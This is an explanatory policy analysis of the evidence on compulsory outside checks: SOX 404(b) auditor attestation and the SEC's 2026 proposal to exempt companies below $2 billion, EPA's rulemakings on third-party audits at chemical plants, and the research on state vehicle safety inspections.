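GAO looked at 98 companies that, between 2019 and 2023, lost their exemption from auditors' checks on internal controls. The median company's audit fee rose by $219,000, or 13%, in the year of the change. It rose by $80,000 the year before, partly because some companies pay for a trial run, and by $47,000 the year after. Companies usually lose the exemption because they have grown, which also raises audit fees. After controlling for revenue in a regression, GAO still found fees 19% higher at companies without the exemption. Its sample was too small to represent all public companies, and audit fees don't include the time of a company's own staff.

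Other estimates vary widely. The SEC put the total cost at $210,000 per company per year in 2019, and cited a 2017 study that found about $100,000 in audit fees alone. The study on the CLS Blue Sky Blog found much higher costs. It covered companies with a float of $25 million to $125 million from 2004 to 2015 and used a regression discontinuity design, which relies on the assumption that companies just above and just below $75 million differ only in whether they must comply. Companies that had to comply had 50% higher audit fees and 25% higher selling, general and administrative expenses. The 25% difference is surprisingly large for a category that also covers sales staff, marketing and rent, so attestation may not explain all of it.

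### Whether the exemptions did harm

The strongest evidence of harm comes from *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption* (Ge, Koester and McVay, 2017). It estimates that exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees from 2007 to 2014. But some managers wrongly reported that their controls were sound. Their companies performed worse because they did not fix the weaknesses, at an estimated cost of $719 million. Their share prices also fell later than they would have if investors had known about the weaknesses, a delay the study values at $935 million.

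Part of the $935 million is a transfer between investors rather than a loss like the $719 million, because people who sold their shares before the bad news came out got too high a price at the buyers' expense. Even without the $935 million, the estimated cost is nearly twice the saving. The savings went to shareholders of every exempt company, while the losses fell on shareholders of the minority that misreported. The calculation depends on identifying that minority correctly, which is difficult because those companies had said their controls were fine.

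McCallen, Schmardebeck and colleagues (2019) reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Financial Reporting Consequences of Exempting Low-Revenue Issuers from the Internal Control Audit Requirement*, a working paper that they revised in 2024 to cover the 2020 exemption. They used a difference-in-differences design, measuring how reporting changed at companies below the $100 million revenue line and subtracting the change at companies just over it, which still needed an attestation. This removes the effect of events that hit both groups equally, such as the pandemic. They found no evidence that the newly exempt companies had more material weaknesses, misstatements or abnormal accruals (accounting adjustments that can be a sign of manipulated profits).

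Two more studies of small companies found little benefit from attestation. The study on the CLS Blue Sky Blog found that companies subject to it did not have more reliable accounts. *Is SOX 404(A) management internal control reporting an effective alternative* (2017) looked at companies worth less than $150 million, whose managers had to start publishing their own assessments in 2007. After that, the likelihood of material misstatements fell further at these companies than at slightly larger ones that also had an auditor's attestation. This suggests that requiring managers to assess their controls achieves much of the benefit at a lower cost.

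GAO's evidence on reliability is weaker than its evidence on fees. GAO drew a random sample of 100 restatements (corrections to published accounts) from 2022 and 2023. Among exempt companies, 41 of 56 cited both ineffective controls and material weaknesses, compared with 26 of the 44 others. If the two groups were alike, chance would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in seven. The sample contains only companies that restated, so it cannot show whether exempt companies restate more often.

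Simple comparisons of all companies are also hard to interpret, because small and young companies tend to have weaker controls whether or not an auditor tests them. In recent years managers reported material weaknesses at about 42% of companies in the smallest category, where no company needs an auditor's attestation, at 16% of accelerated filers and at 5% of large accelerated filers. The gap in restatement rates is much smaller. SEC figures for 2014 to 2016, which GAO reproduces, put material restatements at 2.5% of companies a year in the smallest category and 2.7% among accelerated filers. The rate for emerging growth companies, which are exempt but also young, was 4%.

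### Why the studies disagree

The regression discontinuity study and the study by Ge and colleagues point in opposite directions, more likely because they measure different things than because they cover different periods. Both cover much the same years and similar companies. The first compares average reliability on the two sides of a threshold. The second estimates the dollar losses at companies that hid or missed their weaknesses, and a few large losses can add up to a large total while barely changing an average.

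The count of material weaknesses can also miss a decline in controls, because an exemption changes who looks for weaknesses. Suppose 20 of 100 companies have a material weakness, and managers and auditors together find 16. After an exemption, 24 companies have one, but managers working alone find only two-thirds of them, again 16. The published count stays the same, though controls have got worse. McCallen and colleagues partly guard against this by also counting misstatements, which do not depend on the managers' assessment. However, misstatements can take years to come out, and companies that had an attestation until 2020 would have entered the exemption with controls an auditor had recently tested.

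A biotechnology firm with no sales has no revenue to misstate, and the SEC cites research finding that companies with little or no revenue restate their financial results less often than others. A finding that the 2020 exemption was harmless may therefore not hold for a manufacturer with thousands of customers.

The check is also not very sensitive. GAO describes a 2023 study of companies whose accounts later proved unreliable. At 34% of them, auditors had given an adverse opinion on controls while the accounts were wrong or in the year before. At the other 66%, auditors had passed the controls and changed their opinion only after the problem became public. Early warning in about a third of cases is useful, but researchers would have trouble detecting its effect in a small sample where few companies restate their accounts.

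### One company's choice

An exempt biotechnology company told GAO that losing its exemption would add $900,000 to its costs in the first year. Its audit fee would double from $500,000 to $1 million, and it would spend another $400,000 internally, some of it only once.

Suppose, for illustration, that outside investors hold $400 million of such a company's shares and that a serious restatement would cut the price by 10%. A restatement would cost those investors $40 million, so attestation would have to lower the chance of one by 2.25 percentage points a year to be worth $900,000. Even if the company had the 4% annual restatement rate of emerging growth companies, attestation would have to prevent more than half of restatements. That seems unlikely, so on these numbers the company is right not to buy it. If the $400,000 were entirely a one-off cost, attestation would have to prevent about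 three in ten restatements in later years.

Attestation might also pay for itself by making investors willing to pay more for new shares. If the company planned to raise $100 million, a price increase of less than 1% would cover the first year's cost. There is some evidence for this effect. GAO cites studies showing that, after the JOBS Act, emerging growth companies sold their first shares at larger discounts or had wider gaps between buying and selling prices. But that law relaxed several disclosure rules at once, so these studies cannot show how much investors would pay for attestation alone.

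Exempt companies rarely buy an auditor's attestation of their internal controls. The SEC estimates that fewer than 6% obtained one voluntarily in 2024, and the share never exceeded about 7% from 2005 to 2011. McCallen and colleagues interpret the low uptake to mean that companies do not think the check is worth its price. The companies exempted in 2020 strengthen this interpretation, because most stopped buying attestations even though they had already paid the start-up costs.

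But managers decide whether to hire the auditor who would check their own work. If Ge and colleagues are right, most of the harm comes from a minority of companies with hidden weaknesses, and managers who are hiding something have the least reason to volunteer. Investors may also trust the whole market more if they know that auditors test everyone's controls, and the SEC warns that companies may ignore such benefits to outsiders when they decide. Low uptake is therefore good evidence that attestation isn't worth its cost to a typical small company, but not that a voluntary system would catch the companies that need it.

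For a company with a float of $1.9 billion, the same 10% fall would cost investors $190 million, so a $900,000 attestation would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a restatement by about half a percentage point. But large accelerated filers restate less often, at about 1.5% a year in 2014 to 2016, so attestation would still have to prevent roughly a third of their restatements, and more if the larger company paid a higher fee. Studies of the existing exemptions do not show whether it would, because they covered much smaller companies or companies with little revenue.

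### The proposal to raise the threshold to $2 billion

On 19 May 2026 the SEC proposed to abolish the accelerated filer category and require attestation only for a smaller group of large accelerated filers. Companies in that group would need a float of at least $2 billion for two consecutive years and five years of reporting to the SEC.

| Company | Attestation now | Under the proposal |
|---|---|---|
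| Float below $75 million | No | No |
| Float of $75 million to $700 million, revenue below $100 million | No | No |
| Float of $75 million to $700 million, revenue of $100 million or more | Yes, unless an emerging growth company | No |
| Float of $700 million to $2 billion | Yes, after the first year | No |
| Float of $2 billion or more, less than five years of reporting | Yes, after the first year | No |
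| Float of $2 billion or more, at least five years of reporting | Yes | Yes |

The proposal would newly exempt 1,596 companies, about 27% of all those that file on the SEC's domestic forms and nearly 60% of those that now need an attestation. The 19% of companies that would remain in the top category hold 93.5% of the total public float, which the SEC cites to argue that the risk to investors is limited. In a comment letter, the law professor George Georgiev objects that this argument treats the market as one portfolio, whereas disclosure law protects the investors in each company (Georgiev, 2026).

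The SEC also argues that it is restoring an earlier balance. When it created the large accelerated category in 2005, the $700 million threshold covered about 18% of companies and 95% of the float. Because share prices have risen, it now covers 35% of companies. This argument is fair for filing deadlines, which were the purpose of the category, but much weaker for attestation, which had a $75 million threshold in 2005. The SEC calculates that a $700 million threshold would now be $3.85 billion if it had risen with the S&P 500. Raising $75 million by the same proportion gives about $410 million, roughly a fifth of what the SEC proposes.

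The SEC's other main reason for the proposal is the falling number of public companies. SEC chairman Paul Atkins, who wants to "Make IPOs Great Again" (an IPO, or initial public offering, is a company's first sale of shares to the public), points out that American exchanges list about 4,700 companies, down from about 7,800 in 1997. That decline began five years before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The SEC cites some research that attributes it to compliance costs and some that attributes it to mergers, the growth of private capital and changes in what large investors want to buy. GAO found that the JOBS Act's effect on the number of IPOs was unclear, which is a bad sign for a proposal that would extend the same kind of relief.

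The five-year condition has drawn particular criticism because it ignores size. Georgiev lists companies that now have an attestation and would no longer need one once the rule took effect. They include the power equipment maker GE Vernova, with a float of $144 billion and about 75,000 employees, and GE HealthCare, with a float of $34 billion. Both were parts of General Electric for decades and became separate companies only recently. GE Vernova can surely afford attestation, and its accounts are so complex that its short life as a separate company is a weak reason to exempt it.

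Mondaq's *SEC's Filer Status Proposal*, a summary of the public comments, reports support for simpler filer categories and disagreement over attestation. Supporters of the proposal say the cost of attestation diverts money from investment, especially at small and mid-sized companies. Some researchers sent evidence that companies exempted for low revenue had issued more shares and invested more, with no detectable decline in reporting quality, but they warned the SEC not to extend their findings to the much larger companies the proposal covers.

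The SEC estimates that the whole package, which also cuts disclosures on pay and business risks, would save companies $1.87 billion a year. It puts the costs at only $73,960 a year, because the only costs it could quantify were increases in compliance work. It discusses investors' losses from weaker controls but does not estimate their size. Attestation probably accounts for a minority of the savings. If all 1,596 companies dropped it and each saved GAO's median of $219,000, the total would be about $350 million a year, though the SEC expects larger companies to save more than the median.

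The comment period ended on 20 July 2026. *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026), a review by the law firm A&O Shearman dated 23 November, reported that the SEC expected to issue final rules in early 2027. Opponents could then sue. Georgiev argues that Congress, in letting the SEC define two filing categories, did not give it the power to exempt most public companies. He invokes the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear permission from Congress before an agency makes a decision of vast economic or political importance.

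Under the legal test from *State Farm*, the SEC would also have to address its own earlier reasoning. In 2020 it considered exempting all companies in its "smaller reporting company" category, most of which have a float below $250 million. It decided against this, saying that a wider exemption could make accounts less reliable and leave investors less able to make informed decisions. It now proposes a threshold eight times as high, arguing that the savings justify the loss of assurance. A&O Shearman doubts that the changes will outlast the current administration, which is entering its last two years. A later commission could restore the attestation duty by redefining the same categories, but it would need a new proposal and another round of public comment.

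## Third-party safety audits at chemical plants, 2017 to 2026

Since 1996, American plants that handle large quantities of dangerous chemicals have had to audit their own safety programmes every three years. EPA has twice adopted a rule that would require some of them to hire an outside auditor after an accident. It rescinded the 2017 version before any plant had to comply. In February 2026 it proposed to rescind or narrow the 2024 version, which plants do not have to follow until May 2027. EPA's main reason is that it has no data showing that these audits work. That is largely true, partly because it rescinded the first rule.

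### What the Risk Management Program requires

In 1990 Congress told EPA to write rules that prevent accidental chemical releases "to the greatest extent practicable". The resulting Risk Management Program covers any site that keeps more than a set quantity of a listed toxic or flammable substance in a process. There were 11,510 such sites in 2023. Many are refineries and chemical works, and others include utilities, fertiliser dealers and food plants that use ammonia for refrigeration. Each site must send EPA a plan that describes its worst-case accident, its accident history and how it prevents releases.

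EPA sorts processes into three levels. Program 1 has minimal duties and covers processes that have had no accident with off-site effects in the past five years and that could not affect a school, hospital or similar place even in the worst case. Program 3 has the most duties and covers processes in certain industries and those subject to a similar Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) workplace standard. Everything else falls into Program 2, which EPA designed largely for simpler processes at smaller businesses.

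Plants in Programs 2 and 3 must audit their compliance every three years. At a cold store, for example, the auditor might check that the written procedures match the equipment in use and that mechanics have tested the ammonia relief valves on schedule. At least one person on the audit must know the process, but everyone on it may be an employee, so a plant can audit itself. The plant must then write a report, decide on a response to each finding, correct any deficiencies and keep its two most recent reports.

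### Four rulemakings in nine years

In August 2013, after an explosion at a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, killed 15 people, President Obama ordered agencies to improve safety at chemical plants. EPA published its rule on 13 January 2017, a week before President Trump took office. Any Program 2 or 3 plant would need a third-party audit after a reportable accident, meaning one that caused deaths, injuries or significant property damage on site, or known harm or evacuations off site. EPA argued that poor compliance audits had made past accidents more severe. According to Mondaq's *RMP Rulemaking Redux* (2026), a legal history of the program, plants had until 2021 or 2022 to comply with the main provisions.

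The new administration began by delaying the rule for 20 months, from June 2017 to February 2019, while EPA reconsidered it. Community groups, several states and a steelworkers' union sued, and in August 2018 the federal appeals court in Washington struck down the delay in *Air Alliance Houston v. EPA*. The Clean Air Act lets EPA suspend a rule for up to three months during a reconsideration, and the judges held that EPA could not use its general rulemaking power to get around that limit. They also found that the agency had not adequately explained the delay.

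The challengers won the case but did not save the audit requirement. The rule came into force in September 2018, when plants still had more than two years to prepare for their first outside audit. The court had confirmed that EPA could change the program's requirements through a full rulemaking, and EPA had already proposed one. In December 2019, EPA rescinded the audit requirement along with the other main accident prevention measures. EPA's *Final Risk Management Program (RMP) Reconsideration Rule*, its summary of the change, cites security risks, regulatory consistency and "reasonable consideration of costs".

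After another change of president, EPA proposed in 2022 to bring back the audits for plants that had two accidents in five years, and for refineries and chemical plants that had one accident and were within a mile of a similar plant. The stricter final rule of March 2024 required an audit after any reportable accident. EPA reasoned that people living nearby should not have to go through a second accident before an independent auditor arrives. The rule also let regulators order an audit if conditions at a plant could lead to an accident.

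Industry groups objected to the 2024 rule at once. EPA's page on the rule, *Risk Management Program Safer Communities by Chemical Accident Prevention Final Rule*, records a petition from a coalition that included the American Chemistry Council, the American Petroleum Institute and the US Chamber of Commerce. EPA rejected the petition in December 2024, but in March 2025, after President Trump returned to office, it announced that it would reconsider the rule. Its proposal of 24 February 2026 offers two options for audits.

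| Version | When a plant needs an outside audit | When the duty applies |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 rule | After one reportable accident | From 2021 or 2022, but EPA rescinded it first |
| 2019 rule | Only if an enforcement settlement requires it | No general duty |
| 2024 rule | After one reportable accident, or if a regulator orders it | From 10 May 2027 |
| 2026 proposal, full rescission | Only if an enforcement settlement requires it | No general duty |
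| 2026 proposal, modified audits | After two reportable accidents in five years | From three years after the final rule, for ten years |

EPA later extended the comment period by a month, to 11 May 2026. Mondaq reported that EPA expected to publish a final rule in late 2026. Earthjustice, an environmental law group that opposes the change, still described it as a proposal on 24 September 2026 in *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention*, and no final version seems to have appeared since. If EPA has not issued a final rule by 10 May 2027, the 2024 duty will apply as written. The *Air Alliance Houston* ruling makes another long postponement legally risky.

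### EPA's reasons in 2026

EPA accepts that some plants audit themselves badly, and it says the outside audits it has required in enforcement settlements brought clear benefits in those cases. It plans to keep requiring them in settlements, but says it cannot work out from those cases which other plants need an outside audit or how much the audits would improve compliance.

In 2022 EPA supported its proposal by pointing to successful audit programmes elsewhere. It now considers programmes run by other federal and state agencies too different to compare, and notes that those run by trade associations are voluntary. There were no figures for any of these programmes showing that compliance improves when an outside audit replaces a self-audit.

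EPA also doubts that there are enough qualified auditors. Many firms raised this problem in 2022, and in 2016 an OSHA panel on small businesses had recommended more study of the supply of auditors and how independent they need to be. EPA adds that a poor audit could lead a plant's safety staff to spend their time on misguided recommendations instead of real hazards.

The worry about bad audits is reasonable, but finding enough auditors looks manageable. Plants reported 81 accidents in 2023, so even the one-accident rule would require roughly 80 audits in a similar year. Only the lead auditor has to meet the independence criteria, and the rest of the team may include the plant's own employees. About 30 lead auditors doing two or three audits each could cover the whole country, although very few people might be qualified to audit some unusual processes.

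EPA's last reason for rescinding the audit requirement is that its own "inconsistency has caused regulatory uncertainty" for plants. But another reversal would not end the uncertainty, because a later administration could reinstate the audits, as EPA did in 2024.

### How much the audits cost

EPA estimates that the whole 2026 proposal would save firms between $234.7 million and $240.3 million a year. Abolishing outside audits would save $7.5 million, about 3% of that. The modified version would save $1.9 million, less than 1%. Most of the savings come from changes to the 2024 rule's provisions on safer technology, which require refineries and chemical plants to look for less dangerous methods and some of them to adopt one. These changes would save about $214 million a year, more than 85% of the total before EPA subtracts the new proposal's costs.

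Cost is a good explanation for why industry opposed the 2024 rule as a whole, but it is a weak reason to drop the audits. The audits' $7.5 million cost works out to about $650 per site across the whole program, but in practice it would fall on plants that had just had an accident. If each of the 81 accidents in 2023 had led to one audit, the average cost would have been about $93,000, which is a lot for a small cold store but little for a refinery.

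The audits would also have to prevent only a little harm to be worth their cost. *EPN Comments on Risk Management Programs* (2026), by the Environmental Protection Network, a group of former EPA staff, cites EPA's 2024 finding that accidents at plants in the program cause about $540 million in damage a year. Preventing 1.4% of that would pay for the audits. The share they would actually need to prevent is higher, because an audit can only help at a plant that has already had an accident. If such plants cause a quarter of the damage, for example, the audits would have to prevent between 5% and 6% of the damage there. That is still a small share, but EPA is right that nobody has shown the audits would prevent that much.

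EPA estimates that keeping some audits and learning whether they work would cost about $5.6 million a year more than the other option.

### Falling accident counts

EPA also cites a fall in reportable accidents, from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023, as evidence for the rollback. It concludes that many plants already had successful prevention programmes.

The fall in accidents is probably real. The number of registered sites shrank from 12,396 to 11,510, but accidents per site still dropped by about 40%. Late reporting can't explain the fall either. A 2021 comment to EPA put the share of accidents reported late at 6.7%, and allowing for that share would raise the 2023 count only to about 87. Fewer accidents also leave less harm for audits to prevent, which is a fair point in EPA's favor.

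However, the trend cannot show whether outside audits would have reduced accidents further, because plants were not required to have them in any of those years. Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) makes this objection and adds that 335 accidents in the same period had effects outside the plant. The annual total also gives a small leak the same weight as the October 2024 hydrogen sulphide release at the PEMEX refinery in Deer Park, Texas, which killed two workers and injured about 35 people.

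EPA's figures on repeat accidents support the 2024 rule more than its repeal. Of the 801 plants that had an accident between 2004 and 2013, 522 (65%) did not have another within ten years. EPA argues from this that an audit after every first accident would often be wasted, and says it lacks the data to predict which plants will have a second one. But the other 35% did have another accident, while about 6% of all sites in the program (757 plants) had at least one between 2014 and 2023. A plant that has had an accident is therefore more than five times as likely as a typical site to have one in the next decade.

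Part of that difference is due to the size and type of plant, since a big refinery has more that can go wrong than a warehouse with one ammonia system. The comparison still shows that a first accident is a useful warning sign, so it makes sense to look for problems at plants that have had one. It does not prove that an auditor would help.

### A duty repealed before it could produce evidence

EPA says that recent data have not shown that the 2024 requirements reduce accidents, but most of those requirements do not apply until 2027, so the data could not have shown this. The same was true of the 2017 requirements in 2019. Both times, EPA acted more than a year before the first audits were due. The 2017 rule therefore produced no audit results that could have informed the 2024 rule, and the 2024 rule may produce none to inform later decisions.

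Supporters of a new safety requirement can rarely prove in advance that it will work, because the best evidence comes from using it. If lack of proof is enough to justify repeal, opponents can defeat almost any new requirement by acting before it takes effect. Long lead times, which regulators grant so that firms can prepare, give opponents more time to do so.

The chance to learn whether the audits work does not by itself justify keeping them. A regulator should have some reason to expect a benefit before it imposes a cost, and the promise of later evidence could be used to defend almost any rule. EPA first discussed outside audits in 1995 and could have tested them at a few plants before 2017, but in three decades it has collected very little data on them.

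Some of the evidence may already be in EPA's files. In the 2026 proposal, EPA says it "could begin to aggregate information" on the audits it has required in enforcement settlements. The plants in those settlements are not typical, because EPA had caught them breaking the rules, but their accident and inspection records from before and after the audits would still provide some evidence. The missing evidence could matter in court, since the *State Farm* test generally requires an agency to explain why it did not look for more evidence before revoking a rule.

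### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on outside audits of industrial plants comes from India. In the state of Gujarat, plants with a high potential to pollute must have an outside auditor measure their emissions each year and report the results to the state regulator. Under the usual system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high readings risked losing the client.

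Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested a different audit system in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Working with the regulator, they randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to the new system for two years and left the other 240 under the old rules. Plants in the new system no longer picked their auditors, who were assigned at random and received a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated the auditors' measurements at some plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

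Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), when the true figure was 59%, and many of their readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Plants under the new rules cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the worst polluters. The researchers had assigned plants at random, so the difference between the groups is strong evidence that the new rules caused the improvement.

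The Gujarat experiment compared two kinds of outside audit, so it cannot show whether outside audits are better than self-audits. It does show that hiring an outside auditor does not by itself ensure an accurate report. Under the 2024 rule, a plant would still choose and pay its own auditor, as in the old Gujarat system. The rule has some safeguards, including a ban on the auditor taking a job with the plant's owner for two years after the report. EPA's modified option would remove that ban because, EPA says, it discourages scarce experts and no data show it reduces accidents. The Gujarat results are a reason to be wary of that change, because they suggest that an auditor's financial ties to the plant strongly affect what the auditor reports.

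Not all of Gujarat's methods would transfer easily to chemical plants. An engineer can check a measurement of soot in a chimney by repeating it, but deciding whether a refinery maintains its valves properly takes judgement, so two honest auditors might disagree. Randomly assigning auditors and paying them from a central fund would work in either setting, but EPA's proposal does not discuss these methods.

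### The Chemical Safety Board and industry

The Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) is a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents and recommends changes but cannot enforce them. It has commented on each round of EPA's rulemaking, most recently on 5 May 2026. According to Safety+Health's *EPA’s proposed chemical safety revisions would ‘hinder’ good practices, safety board says*, the CSB told EPA that the proposal would compromise "more than a decade of safety progress". The comment was about the whole proposal, but EPA had justified outside audits in 2017 and 2024 partly by citing CSB investigations that found poor compliance audits at plants with serious accidents.

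CSB investigations are useful for explaining how one accident happened, but much less useful for estimating how many accidents audits would prevent. The CSB visits plants where something has gone wrong, so it does not know how many other plants had equally poor self-audits and no accident.

Nineteen states, the District of Columbia and Harris County, Texas, also want to keep the 2024 version. In *Rulemaking Comments of the Attorneys General* (2026), they argue that a lack of rigorous audits contributed to several accidents, and that EPA's proposal is arbitrary given the evidence that outside audits can improve safety.

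Industry groups generally want rules that set a goal and let each plant decide how to reach it. The Chlorine Institute's *CI Urges Changes in RMP Proposed Rule to Support a Performance-Based Approach* (2026) makes this argument, mainly about power failures and emergencies. It is a good argument against telling a refinery which technology to install, but a weaker one against audits. A plant that chooses its own methods still needs someone to check whether they work, and if only the plant checks, it can easily miss the goal without anyone noticing.

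### Whether the modified option would settle the question

EPA describes its modified option as a way to "clearly and finally identify the effectiveness" of outside audits. The audit requirement would end after ten years. Until then, EPA would collect data on the audits and compare accidents, violations and compliance at the plants before and after them. Plants would still have to respond to each finding within 90 days and have a senior officer certify the response, but they would no longer have to send the results to the board of directors.

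This plan would probably not give a clear answer. Between 2019 and 2023, 57 plants had more than one accident, so a decade at that rate would yield fewer than 120 audited plants. Every plant that met the condition would be audited, leaving no similar unaudited group for comparison. A before-and-after comparison would also overstate the audits' effect, because plants would enter the programme after an unusually bad five years, and many would have fewer accidents in the next five even without an audit.

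A trial like the one in Gujarat would be more informative. EPA could keep the one-accident trigger and randomly choose half of the plants that meet it for an outside audit. At the 2014 to 2023 rate, that would give about 380 plants in each group over a decade. If 35% of plants without an outside audit had another accident, the trial would need about 330 plants in each group to have a good chance of detecting a drop to 25%. Counting repeat accidents would take years, but inspectors could compare violations in the two groups much sooner.

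## Compulsory vehicle safety inspections in American states

Pennsylvania has required vehicle inspections since 1929, and researchers have studied such inspections since the 1970s, so their record is much longer than that of outside audits at chemical plants. Mechanics find defects in millions of cars a year, yet most American studies since 1990 have not found that inspections prevent deaths or injuries. In 1975, 31 states and the District of Columbia required regular inspections. By July 2015 only 16 states did, and Utah, Texas and New Hampshire have dropped the requirement since then.

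### What a garage checks and who pays

In most of these states, car owners take their cars to a garage once a year. A mechanic checks the brakes, tyres, steering, lights, windscreen and other parts against the state's standards. Tyre tread, for example, must be at least 2/32 of an inch deep. If the car passes, the owner gets a sticker. If it fails, the owner must have it repaired. Police can ticket drivers who have no valid sticker.

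According to GAO's *Vehicle Safety Inspections* (2015), every state with an inspection programme except Delaware licensed private garages to do the inspections. Owners usually paid the garage a fee, which was $14.50 in Texas and $55 in Rhode Island, where the fee included an emissions test. Delaware inspected cars for free at four state-run sites.

Private garages have a conflict of interest that can make inspections too strict or too lax. A mechanic who fails a car may be paid to fix it, which is a reason to invent faults. But inspections earn little compared with other work, so a garage may prefer to pass cars quickly and keep its customers happy, much as auditors in Gujarat avoided reporting high pollution readings. State officials told GAO about both problems. A 2008 review for North Carolina's legislature found that inspections there took five minutes on average, when a thorough one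 should take 15 to 30. *Policy Ineffectiveness or Offsetting Behavior* (Poitras and Sutter, 2002) cites evidence that some drivers look for garages that do lax or fraudulent inspections.

### Federal pressure and its end

The Highway Safety Act of 1966 let the Department of Transportation withhold 10% of a state's federal highway money if the state did not follow federal safety standards. From 1967 those standards included periodic vehicle inspections, and 11 states started programmes between 1967 and 1969. In 1976 Congress limited the department's power to withhold the money, which in practice turned the requirement into a recommendation. Ten states had ended their programmes by 1982.

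States that had started inspecting under this pressure were much more likely to stop than states with older programmes. Of the 11 states on GAO's list that began between 1967 and 1969, all but Missouri had repealed their programmes by 2015. Of the 21 programmes older than the federal standards, 15 were still running. Congress had not repealed any state's inspection law, but many of those laws did not last long without the threat.

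### Texas and New Hampshire

Texas legislators voted in 2023 to end safety inspections for private cars from January 2025. A similar bill had passed the state Senate in 2017 but stalled. Cars in 17 mostly urban counties still needed an emissions test, and owners had to keep paying the state's $7.50 share of the old inspection fee when they registered a car.

Supporters of repeal in Texas argued that inspections took drivers' time and money without making roads safer. *Costs of Texas Passenger Vehicle Safety Inspection* (2018), a policy brief, argued that driver behaviour such as speeding and inattention explains most crashes in the state, and that there is little evidence that inspections improve the condition of cars. For the second claim, it cited Poitras and Sutter, whose data ended in 1967.

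In New Hampshire, Republican legislators put the repeal of inspections in the two-year state budget in June 2025, so the final vote was on the whole budget. They said the public wanted inspections to end. Deputy House Speaker Steven Smith called inspections a cash grab. CBS News' *Elimination of mandatory car inspections in New Hampshire on hold* (2026) reported that he pointed to the other states "where everybody didn't die" after repeal. Mechanics and car dealers testified that inspections promote safety.

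Garages earn money from inspections and want to keep them, unlike the chemical companies, which paid for audits and wanted to end them. Each driver pays little for inspections, but there are so many drivers that legislators have a strong reason to listen to them.

The repeal led to a lawsuit because New Hampshire also stopped testing emissions, whereas Texas and New Jersey had kept their emissions tests. Since 1990 the Clean Air Act has placed New Hampshire in the Ozone Transport Region, a group of north-eastern states that share responsibility for reducing smog. The emissions tests were part of the state's plan for meeting that duty. New Hampshire could drop its safety checks on its own but needed EPA's approval to change the plan, and it did not formally apply until December 2025.

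That month Gordon-Darby, the company that ran the emissions testing, sued. On 27 January 2026 a federal judge ordered the state to continue the programme, but the state never resumed it. The Keene Sentinel's *Appeals court halts lower-court ruling that NH continue vehicle inspections* (2026) reports that the Executive Council, an elected body that approves state contracts, refused to extend the company's contract. In April an appeals court suspended the judge's order, finding that she had probably been wrong to conclude that the company had adequately alleged a violation.

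Gordon-Darby later withdrew its suit, but its lawyers are supporting a similar one by a resident with asthma. EPA proposed in August to exempt New Hampshire from emissions testing, and New Hampshire Bulletin's *NH Republicans celebrate end of vehicle inspections as EPA head visits* (2026) reported that the agency aimed to publish a final decision by the end of 2026. If EPA approves the change then, its approval will come almost a year after the state ended inspections. Many drivers skipped inspections while they were still compulsory, and garages carried out 33% fewer in November 2025 than a year before.

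### Comparing states

States that inspect cars tend to have fewer road deaths, but many of them are in the north-east, where roads and driving differ from those in the rest of the country. In *The Effectiveness of Vehicle Safety Inspections*, Merrell, Poitras and Sutter (1999) accounted for this by tracking all 50 states from 1981 to 1993. They used a fixed-effects model, which compares each state with itself over time, so that permanent differences between states cannot affect the result. The estimate relies on the 15 states that changed their inspection rules in those years. They found that inspections had no significant effect on deaths or injuries. When they left out the fixed effects, inspections seemed to reduce deaths significantly, which may explain why some earlier studies had found a benefit.

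Merrell and colleagues cite a 1994 study by Theodore Keeler that compared counties and found inspections effective in 1970 but not in 1980. If that is right, inspections may have been worth requiring when the federal government first pushed for them but lost their value as cars became more reliable.

In *It's No Accident*, Hoagland and Woolley (2018) studied New Jersey, which stopped safety inspections in August 2010. Using fatal-crash records from 2000 to 2015, they compared the state with a "synthetic" New Jersey, a weighted average of states that kept inspections, with the weights chosen to track New Jersey's record before the repeal. For deaths involving car failure, the average was mostly Massachusetts, Virginia and Rhode Island. After 2010 the real New Jersey did no worse than the synthetic one. To check whether this was luck, they repeated the calculation for each of the other inspecting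 states as if it had repealed its programme, and New Jersey's result was well within the range of results for those states.

GAO reached a similar but more cautious conclusion. It asked for crash data from five jurisdictions that had ended inspections and got enough from only two, New Jersey and Oklahoma. In both, crashes involving a failed component were about 2% to 3% of all crashes before and after repeal, and the rate per mile driven did not change significantly. GAO warned that better enforcement of traffic laws in the same years could have hidden an effect of repeal.

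### The evidence in favour

The main recent study that supports inspections is *The Impact of Periodic Passenger Vehicle Safety Inspection Programs on Roadway Fatalities* (Acharya, AitBihiOuali and colleagues, 2023). It covers every state and also uses fixed effects, but with more years and more data than Merrell and colleagues had. It estimates that states with inspections had 5.5% fewer deaths per registered car, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.4% to 10.6%. A second model, with more years but fewer control variables, estimates a 2.8% reduction. A January 2022 draft by the same researchers gave 2.8% as its headline result.

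The 5.5% estimate is hard to reconcile with the records of what causes crashes. Police recorded a defect in only about 3% of the fatal crashes in the same data, so inspections could not have cut deaths by 5.5% even if they had prevented all of those crashes. The researchers believe that police miss many defects, which is probably true. GAO cites an NHTSA survey in which investigators examined more than 5,000 crashes in detail and found failed components in 6.8%. But even at that rate, inspections would have to prevent about four-fifths of crashes involving a defect to cut deaths by 5.5%.

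The study's causal evidence is weaker still. Its method requires an outside factor that affects deaths only by influencing whether a state inspects cars. The researchers used the shares of fatal crashes three years earlier that involved speeding and drunk driving, but those shares can affect deaths in other ways, for instance by leading police to crack down on drunk drivers. The resulting estimate, that inspections cut road deaths by about a third, is not believable.

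CITA's *The benefits of safety inspection in the US* discloses that CITA, an international body for the inspection industry, partly supported the research. That is a reason to examine the study closely, but its problems would exist whoever had paid for it.

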